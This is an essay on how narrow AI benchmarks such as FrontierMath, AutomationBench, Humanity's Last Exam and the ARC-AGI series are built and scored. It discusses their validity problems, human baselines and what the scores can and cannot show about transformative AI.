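# Testing AI on specific tasks: finding where it falls short of people, and what narrow tests can and cannot say about transformative AI

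## What task tests measure and what people infer from them

A task-specific AI test is a fixed set of tasks of one kind with a scoring rule. It becomes a benchmark when its makers publish it and people use it to compare systems. Researchers use the results to judge what a system can do, where it falls short of people, and how general it is, meaning how wide a range of tasks it handles reliably, including unfamiliar ones. Some also use the results to estimate how soon AI might transform the economy.

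A single model can score very differently on different tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (office work) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (multi-step business workflows). A reader who saw only the mathematics score might think that Astra had nearly mastered mathematics and could surely update a customer record. A reader who saw only the office score would probably imagine an assistant that gets a little over half the job right. The workflow score alone would suggest a clerical tool that fails more often than it succeeds. Each of these conclusions goes beyond what the score supports, partly because of how people build and run the tests.

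### The parts of a benchmark

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4, its hardest part, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (Sina, 2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Each contributor did some weeks of research in their own field and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications, and draws on workflow patterns from Zapier's customers (Shepard and Salimans, *AutomationBench*, 2026). A single task may span a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging platform. The agent (a model that acts through software tools) must find the right interfaces itself, follow a policy document and cope with irrelevant or misleading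 records.

A score also depends on the scoring rule. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a model one point if the short program it submits returns the correct answer and nothing otherwise, with no proof required. AutomationBench grades only the final state of the simulated applications, and *AssetForge* (2026), a paper on training agents for this kind of work, gives the official measure as strict completion on the first attempt. An agent that wrote four records correctly and put a wrong date in the fifth would get no credit. If OpenAI followed the official rule, 41.4% is the share of jobs that Astra finished without any error the checker looks for, and Astra may have nearly finished many of the others.

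A human baseline is the measured result of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. OpenAI's table has columns for six models and none for people. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours and that the hardest take several days, but this is an estimate of effort, not a measured score. The lack of a baseline matters even more for the workflow test. Experienced office staff might score 95% on AutomationBench, or they might overlook enough policy details to score 60%, so Astra's 41.4% could be far below the human score or much closer to it.

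Test makers also try to keep a private test set, tasks withheld from developers so that nobody can train a system on them. Two of the 43 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 are public, and Epoch AI reports scores on the other 41, so 40 right answers would give 97.6%. However, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems then in use, with their solutions. A model that had benefited from this access should do better on those 28. GPT-5.4 Pro instead did worse, solving 25% of them and 55% of the problems Epoch AI had held back, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is reassuring about one older model but doesn't show whether Astra benefited from the access.

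Public tasks carry a larger risk. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that its models might have already seen the older vulnerabilities, so it built a second set using 20 from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Still, anyone who had relied on the 100% would have expected a much higher score on the recent vulnerabilities.

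A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* gives GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the prime example, and OpenAI's table lists six models scoring between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and Epoch AI declared it saturated only fourteen months later, when Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved if any model has answered it correctly on any attempt, so this does not show that one model can solve them all in a single run.

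High scores also make errors in the answer key matter more. Epoch AI first estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems contained an error. Its June 2026 revision fixed errors in 42% of the problems, and in Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed 7. A model could lose the point for a right answer where the key was wrong, so some of the apparent weakness at mathematics in the earlier scores may have come from errors in the test.

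### How far the set-up moves a score

A model takes a test inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions (many researchers say "scaffold"). Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems to fix. The score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, moved by up to 15. Differences that large often exceed the gaps between rival models in a launch table. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, was 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another, Business Standard reports.

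A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch AI sent the GPQA Diamond questions to one such model, GLM-4.6, through many of them. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives scores, read off Epoch AI's chart, of around 80% through the best hosts and under 40% through the worst. Scores dropped because some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones, and others rejected requests. Epoch AI counted all of these as wrong answers in this experiment, though it does not do so in its published scores. A reader who sees only a low score of this kind could easily attribute the host's failures to the model.

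Some differences in score may be due to chance, though. Epoch AI also varied the prompt wording and the randomness setting for another open model, gpt-oss, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. It did not consider the spread statistically significant, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions and chance alone can move a single run by about six points either way. The Decoder reported the same spread as a sign of how much configuration matters, without mentioning that Epoch AI did not consider it significant.

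AutomationBench shows how these choices can add up. OpenAI published a score of 41.4% for Astra on this benchmark, which belongs to Zapier, and 18.1% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, used its own implementation and got 69% for Astra and 60% for Sol. The new model more than doubles the old one's score in OpenAI's figures but is only modestly better in the firm's. The two versions may differ in their tasks, how strictly they score or the harness, and the percentages alone don't show which of these produced the gap.

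### Whether a score means what it seems to mean

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If a teacher reads out a spelling test in a noisy room, the marks partly measure hearing. FrontierMath has a version of this problem because it requires only a final answer, not an argument. According to QbitAI, AI systems had solved three problems between them when Tier 4 launched, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but that the models had not justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts in earlier attempts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. His account covers only one problem out of 43, but it is useful because it describes how the model reached its answer, which the score does not show.

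Construct validity can also fail for simpler reasons. The Decoder describes a small coding model, IQuest-Coder, that beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. The test environment was apparently misconfigured and contained each software project's later history, including the fixes. The model read solutions there, so its score on those tasks measured its ability to look up answers.

External validity is the extent to which a result found on a test holds outside it. A learner driver may park perfectly in an empty practice yard, which is a fair test of parking there, and still scrape a car on a busy street. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) describes critics' charge that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons between people and machines. He adds that results transfer badly from benchmarks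 to the real world for many reasons.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, provides an unusually close check on Tier 4 because it tested nearly the same model in the same field at about the same time. It contains 68 conjectures, posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of Astra resolved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and four other leading models resolved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra's total rose to 5.

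The 97.6% is still meaningful. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, picked these conjectures for their interest and difficulty, so they are harder by design. Writing in Lean also adds work that has little to do with having the idea, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability. The two results establish only that a near-perfect score on problems with known answers did not show how the model would do on problems without them. Adamczewski and Bloom add that their test measures solving problems, not finding them, and for many mathematicians finding them is harder.

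### Locating a weakness and forecasting large effects

People use tests for two purposes, and a test that works well for one may work badly for the other. Someone looking for a weakness needs narrow tasks that current systems fail, so that they can trace the failure to a cause. AutomationBench served this purpose well. When Shepard and Salimans published it in April 2026, the best models scored below 10%, and developers could see that agents had trouble with jobs that required working across applications, finding the interfaces and obeying company policy at the same time. Five months later, OpenAI reported a score of 41.4%.

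A forecaster needs tasks that represent the work whose automation would matter, in roughly the right proportions. Tasks chosen because AI systems fail at them are a biased sample of that work. They are also a poor guide to how long those failures will last, since developers can target published weaknesses. According to QbitAI, the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest of the original FrontierMath problems might hold AI off for several years, and Epoch AI wrote that some Tier 4 problems might stay out of AI's reach for decades. Both were right that the problems were extremely hard, but the ones Epoch AI described stayed out of reach for only fourteen months.

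The units of a benchmark can also make its scores hard to interpret. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many benchmark scores have no clear real-world meaning. It raises fewer objections to measures such as how much faster people work with AI help or how much profit an agent makes. The two FrontierMath scores illustrate the problem. The 3% on the Erdős problems may well matter more to mathematics as a field than the 97.6%. It represents two results that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced them, at an expected cost of roughly $10,000 each. People had by definition solved none of the 68 problems.

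Many forecasters want to predict transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who both worked on the subject at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, use the term for AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. They define it by its consequences and don't require any particular list of abilities. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually refers to what a system can do. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Business Standard, describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Human level on a task" is the much smaller claim that a system matches a stated group of people on one kind of task.

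None of these guarantees another. Chess programs passed the best human players in the 1990s with little effect on the economy. A system that could do most of the research in a few important sciences might be transformative even if it still failed at things any adult finds easy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said after the launch that future observers may see Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. The scores on office work and workflows cannot settle whether he is right, if only because OpenAI's table has no human results for comparison.

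Taking one set of tasks to stand for a wider range leads to two errors. One is overestimating AI from a narrow success, as when someone reads the Tier 4 score as the end of mathematics, or when IQuest-Coder drew considerable attention in the days after its release. The other is underestimating AI from a narrow failure. Anyone who concluded in April 2026 that agents were years away from handling business workflows had been proved wrong by September. Both errors are easy to make because AI systems tend to be what researchers often call "jagged", doing well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. Among people, skill at one task is often a fair guide to skill at similar tasks, so it is natural to assume the same of AI.

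Underestimating AI can also do harm. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a speech benchmark that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran in 1987. The leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods on it, and according to the magazine, this contributed to a long decline in interest and funding. Another benchmark revived interest in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin at classifying images from a collection called ImageNet.

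## Arguments about what a passed or failed test shows

Interpreting a person's test score involves many assumptions about what else that person can do. A driving examiner, for example, doesn't check whether the learner can recognise a police officer or find the way home, because people who can steer through traffic can nearly always do these things too. The main theoretical arguments about AI testing concern which of these assumptions still hold when the test-taker is a machine.

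### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce as much of it as they like by building knowledge of the task into the system or training it on more examples. His extreme case is a program that stores a vast number of video-game situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the closest stored one and makes the same move. With enough stored situations, this program could master any game for which its makers can generate unlimited data, but it would be useless for anything else.

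Chess is the classic case. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities people need to play it, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a chess machine would need them too. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and what its makers had learned applied only to similar board games. As of 2019, Chollet likewise knew of no use outside board games for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo or its successor AlphaZero. DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's method to matrix multiplication, but its researchers first had to recast that problem as a game and train a new system, so the researchers supplied much of the flexibility.

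People who build AI systems often complain that as soon as a machine can do a task, critics say the task never required intelligence. Chollet replies that the critics are partly right. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn other things. A chess program may have got its skill from its engineers rather than from any such ability.

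He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills, over a stated range of tasks. For each task the formula is roughly:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The result is averaged over the tasks and over the system's possible courses of training. "Generalisation difficulty" measures how far good behaviour on the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. Suppose a system is trained on two numbers, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If the correct label for −0.1 is "true", that rule gets it wrong, but a program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. The difficulty is 0 when the simplest training rule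 is good enough for the test, and it can rise to 1.

Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts. Experience is the relevant and new information it receives during training, so repeating something the system has already learned adds nothing. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at equally valuable tasks with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. Each system's score is the difficulty divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience. A system that needs 0.2 of experience scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2, while one that needs 0.8 scores 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67. An ordinary benchmark would give both the same score.

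Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that does a job, and no general method can find that length. The formula is more useful as advice to test makers. Chollet recommends using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, allowing about as much practice as a person would get, and explicitly listing the knowledge a test assumes. The ARC tests grew out of this advice.

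Some people dispute Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. This objection does little to weaken his definition, since Chollet claims only that it is useful.

He acknowledges a bigger limitation for anyone interested in economic effects. If you only want a task done, skill at that task is the right thing to measure. A company that wants its invoices processed has no reason to care how much training data the system needed. Whether AI becomes transformative depends on how quickly and cheaply developers can add each new skill. If that takes a week and a few thousand dollars, a system that learns very inefficiently could still take over a great deal of work. But inefficient learning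 becomes a serious obstacle if every new job needs years of data or the work keeps changing.

Chollet also warns against treating human intelligence as general in an absolute sense. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Like AI systems, people are much better at some tasks than others, but they rarely notice this because they write most of the tests.

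### From an exam to a job

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that when a person performs one sophisticated task, we can reasonably assume they can perform many others, but that we can't assume the same of a machine. The blog post *Performance and Competence* discusses his view.

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. The exam works for people because it tests legal knowledge, the part of the job that most people lack. Examiners can assume that a candidate will remember last week's meeting and notice that a client is hiding something. A model may have the legal knowledge without these other abilities, so its pass is weaker evidence that it can do the job.

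However, the argument only removes a reason for believing that the model can do legal work, and isn't evidence that it can't. Someone who dismisses a passed exam and concludes that lawyers' jobs are safe has no evidence for that conclusion, and would need to test the model on legal work to find out.

Some evidence suggests that a model can be good at one task and poor at another that seems closely related. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) states one such finding in its title. This supports what Brooks says about machines, but good scientists may also be poor at forecasting science. Only a matching study of people could show that the gap is peculiar to AI.

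### Whether any set of tasks can stand for general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that testing many things at once does not avoid the problem. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots, another for tall things), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

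Their two main examples are ImageNet, the image collection behind the 2012 breakthrough, and GLUE, a set of language tasks whose full name includes "general language understanding". GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They dropped some because of practical problems such as licensing, awkward formats or "insufficient headroom", meaning that existing systems already did too well. The eight or nine remaining tasks were all in English, and most asked how two sentences were related. ImageNet was far more varied, but one analysis found that 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

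Neither collection was a statistically valid sample of "language" or "vision". Still, when a Microsoft model passed the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues don't think adding more tasks would help. They want benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks, and other methods, such as error analysis, for studying broader abilities.

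I'd put the conclusion more narrowly than they do.

A finite set of questions can support conclusions about a much larger set, as opinion polls do with a thousand voters, if someone has defined the larger set and sampled from it properly. No test can represent intelligence in general, because "everything" is not a defined set. But a test could represent a specific kind of work, such as the tasks that accountants in Ohio did last year, which can be defined at least in principle.

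Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They argue that tests of "intelligence" are based on the assumptions that a fixed set of tasks captures it and that a real inner trait explains success on them. Neither assumption is needed to measure how widely and reliably a system performs. They also show that models with higher scores on the ARC tests don't always rank higher on LMArena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. This is limited evidence, because users' preferences are a rough guide to usefulness.

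A simple definition of generality is a model's average performance across all the tasks in an environment, weighted by how often each task comes up. But an average can hide how models differ. Two models might both succeed 90% of the time, with one failing only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. Another definition therefore compares success with difficulty, and counts a model as more general when its successes are less spread out along the difficulty scale.

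This second measure can rate a weaker model as more general. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none harder, while another does the same up to difficulty 2. The weaker model scores about eleven times as high for generality, because its successes cover a narrower range of difficulty. The measure therefore needs a second figure for how far up the scale a model gets. Under the proposal, someone must also decide which tasks belong to the environment and how much each one counts, which is the problem Raji and colleagues raised.

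### Failures that hide an ability

Failed tests can mislead as well. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows psychology's distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They seem to expect things to fall and just have poor control of their hands.

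He draws three rules for fair comparisons from experiments on image recognition:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network call a cat a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly made the same mistake.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd until one remembers that they must choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
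- **Fit the task to each side.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to lack this sharp drop, but researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit networks, the networks showed it too.

A fair test can also confirm a difference. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky to test whether chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech, but he never mastered its grammar. Firestone's example for machines is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine networks stayed at or near chance on this task even after training, and none of his three rules gives a reason to dismiss the failure.

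A failure by nine networks is good evidence about those networks and their training, but much weaker evidence about what a whole class of systems can ever learn. For example, some researchers had taken failures at visual reasoning as a sign that networks need feedback connections, which let information pass backwards as well as forwards. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that such connections might not be necessary.

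Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024) extends the argument to language models. In one example, people had beaten models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. Models can also fail a problem when they have little room to reason and solve it when they have more, so a failure under a tight limit may not show that they lack the ability.

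It isn't always clear which obstacles make a test unfair. Language models did well on puzzles about how one string of letters changes into another, then did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models couldn't really reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. If the defenders are right, a model with a counting tool should do well again. Without such a test, they could blame any failure on some outside factor.

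Millière and Rathkopf add that a machine may do a task competently without doing it the way people do. A model that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no person would use that method, whereas a model that has memorised a table of sums can't. This fits Chollet's view, because he also objects to skill that doesn't generalise, not to strange methods.

Comparisons can also be unfair because they misjudge what people can do. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that people, unlike algorithms, tire over many trials. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, a critic may say that a model "still makes mistakes that no lawyer would make" without having checked how often lawyers make them.

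Whether the distinction matters depends on the reader's purpose. A hospital choosing software this month should care about performance, because a system that misreads the hospital's forms will do so even if it has the underlying ability. A forecaster should care much more about the cause of a failure, because developers can often fix a bad interface in weeks, while a missing ability may take years to develop.

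### What ten points are worth

A percentage score shows how often a system succeeded on the tasks someone chose to include, which is not the same as measuring its ability. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for a botanist classifying irises, while anyone sorting edible mushrooms from poisonous ones would want 99% or more.

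The same ten-point gain can also have very different effects at different points on the scale. For example, a test might measure success on single steps of a job that has 20 steps, all of which must go right. If errors are independent and the model can't correct them, improving from 50% to 60% on the test raises its chance of finishing the job from practically zero to about 1 in 27,000, which is too small a change for an employer to notice. Improving from 89% to 99% raises that chance from about 10% to 82%.

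In research, as with the Erdős problems, the first successes may matter more than later increases in the success rate. A graph of scores over time therefore can't show on its own whether progress in anything useful is speeding up or slowing down. The order of the scores is more trustworthy. If one model clearly beats another on a good algebra test, it is probably better at algebra, though nobody can say how much better.

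### Tests built from the tasks AI fails

Test makers prefer tasks that current systems fail, since a saturated benchmark is of little use to them. This distorts both the level of the scores and their trend. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 50, and researchers publish those 50 as a new benchmark. Its successor fails only 20 of the 1,000, all of them among the 50, while people fail 100 of the 1,000, spread evenly. On the benchmark, the first model scores 0%, its successor 60% and people 90%. On all 1,000 tasks, the scores are 95%, 98% and 90%.

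| | All 1,000 tasks | The 50-task benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 0% |
| Successor | 98% | 60% |
| People | 90% | 90% |

AI's score on the benchmark has risen from zero to 60%, which is still far below people's. Its score on the full set has risen three points, and it was ahead of people from the start. A newspaper could report the benchmark results as a sudden breakthrough or as a large remaining gap, and both stories would result from how the benchmark was selected from the full set.

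The 60% correctly measures the share of the old model's failures that the successor fixed. That can matter a great deal where failures are expensive, and "three points" would understate the improvement. But the benchmark can't reveal new failures. If the successor also failed ten tasks that the old model had passed, its score on the full set would fall to 97%, while its benchmark score would stay at 60%.

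Selection can even make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose 20 of the old model's 50 failures were slips on tasks it usually gets right. If the researchers ran the same model again, it would get most of those 20 right and score close to 40% on a benchmark where it had scored zero.

Selecting the questions that a model fails also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. If 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, a model that answers those questions correctly will be marked wrong on all ten, and all ten will enter the benchmark. In a benchmark of 50 questions, that raises the error rate from 1% to 20%, and a perfect model could score no more than 80%.

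*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a prominent AI test, contains 2,500 questions from experts in fields ranging from topology to linguistics, according to *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on AI agents that uses the exam. Its makers tried submitted questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer, so low initial scores were a result of the design. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that most models scored below 10% and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, reached about 25%. Some of that rise must reflect better models, but the initial scores near zero didn't measure how much academic knowledge AI had.

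*ReThinker* reports an average above 90% for human experts, but the questions span more than 100 disciplines, so that figure is plausible only for specialists answering in their own fields. A single professor who took the whole exam would probably do very badly. Mathematics makes up 45% of the 2,158 text-only questions, so a model could gain many points by improving only at mathematics.

The exam's answer key also seems to contain errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* cites a July 2025 analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse which, according to its title, found that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. The filter may not have caused most of these errors, but it would have let them through easily, because a model that answered such a question correctly would have been marked wrong.

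## Tests built to be easy for people and hard for AI

Almost nobody could answer most of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so a model's low score on it reveals little about how AI differs from people. Researchers can test for the difference more directly with tasks that ordinary people can do and AI systems can't. The best-known attempt is the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019 alongside his theory of intelligence as efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. The foundation's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI".

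The tests rely only on "core knowledge", which people are born with or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist, that one shape can be inside another, and that some things pursue goals. The tests contain no written language, because it would disadvantage any person or machine that hadn't learned it.

### One task from each generation

A task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells wide and 30 high. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every area enclosed by a green line turns yellow. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Every task has its own rule, so a system can't succeed by remembering answers. Each task also gives too few examples for the statistical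 learning that AI systems usually depend on, because Chollet wanted to expose that dependence.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but harder rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists three things that the AI systems of the time had trouble doing: treating a symbol as standing for something, applying several interacting rules at once, and changing a rule to suit the context. A task about symbols might include a key in which a shape with two holes is red and one with three holes is blue. The solver would then have to colour the other shapes by counting their holes. AI systems checked patterns like these for symmetry and identified which parts connected, but they didn't treat the patterns as having a meaning.

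ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. One public game is code-named ls20 so that its name gives nothing away. A new player has to press keys, watch what changes, and figure out how to finish the level before losing three lives. Pressing keys at random would complete the first level about once in 355 tries. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize designed the games to expose weaknesses in exploring, working out how an environment works, choosing a goal without being told, and planning.

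### How ARC Prize built and checked the games

ARC Prize set up its own game studio and banned numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" from its games. It also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check whether two of its games were too similar, it asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, if two games each needed a 100-line program but a single program of 100 lines or fewer could solve both, they were probably too similar.

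Software then played the games at random, for up to a million steps, to check that they were hard to win by luck. ARC Prize aimed for a success rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 per level, but accepted some lucky wins on the introductory levels.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its prize contest. Testing commercial models carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the developers' servers. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public ones should help less.

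### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where about ten people tried each game. Each person had one attempt, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people completed every level. ARC Prize tried out 414 candidate games and revised or dropped those that didn't qualify. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from the entry rule, and would be true even if most people failed most of the games.

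ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each public game. All ten players completed the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. Across the 25 games, players completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Excluding one game with 54 attempts raises the share to 45%. People would presumably do worse on the private games, which are harder.

Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. If he means individual players, this is inconsistent with the completion figures. Most attempts on the public games ended with at least one level unfinished, and because later levels count for more, a player who misses only the last of ten levels can score at most 82% for that game.

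The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 has the same origin. ARC Prize tested 400 people on 1,417 tasks, with nine or ten people trying each, and kept only tasks that at least two people solved within two attempts. A task that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify. The panel therefore scores 100% even if no single member could solve every task, whereas a model has to solve them all itself.

The human data are still much better than those behind most AI benchmarks. ARC Prize tested people on the same tasks as the models, gave them the same starting information, and published their moves on the public games. The data show that completing the games takes no special training, even though the average person can't complete all of them.

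### How a game becomes a percentage

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns, and not just whether they win. For each completed level, the calculation is:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a cap

"Human actions" is roughly the median number of actions taken by the testers who completed the level. If that number is 10 and a model needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the model scores 1%. A model that needs 20 actions scores 25%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score.

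Because of the squaring, trial and error scores poorly. The winning program in a preview contest in August 2025, a small neural network, scored 12.58%. It learned which actions changed the screen, then explored as widely as it could to try to find a solution by chance.

In practice, a model could not earn the 1% in this example. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so a model that needed 100 would be stopped after 50 and score zero. The lowest possible score for completing a level is therefore 4%.

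In a five-level game, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last is worth one-third. A model that matched people on the first level of every game and failed all the rest would score 6.7%. The best models scored below 1% at launch, so they must have failed most of the first levels or completed them very inefficiently.

The paper's text caps a level's score at 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. The intended cap is probably 115%, because ARC Prize also announced that figure. The difference is irrelevant for a weak model but matters near the top of the scale, where extra credit on some levels can make up for a poor result on another.

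Suppose a model earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, and the median person needs 100 actions for the fifth. The model can take up to 119 actions on that level under the text's rule, or 167 under the formula, and still get full marks for the game. ARC Prize states that a score of 100% means AI has at least matched the median person on every level, which isn't quite right under either rule.

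ARC Prize also changed the scoring rules soon after launch. It had originally compared models with the second-best tester and given no extra credit for beating people. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 under those rules. The April version of the paper gives the same model 0.50%, though the way it played probably hadn't changed.

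### The scores since 2019

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Grid puzzles | Grid puzzles with harder rules | Games without instructions |
| Early AI score | 20% (2020) | Under 5% (May 2025) | 0.50% (March 2026) |
| Later AI score | 97.5% (July 2026) | 90.4% (July 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

The best score on the first test stayed around 34% between 2020 and early 2024, even though developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in that time, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical report on the second test. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), scored nearly 76%. With much more computing power, it exceeded the human baseline of 85%, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges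 for reasoning models*.

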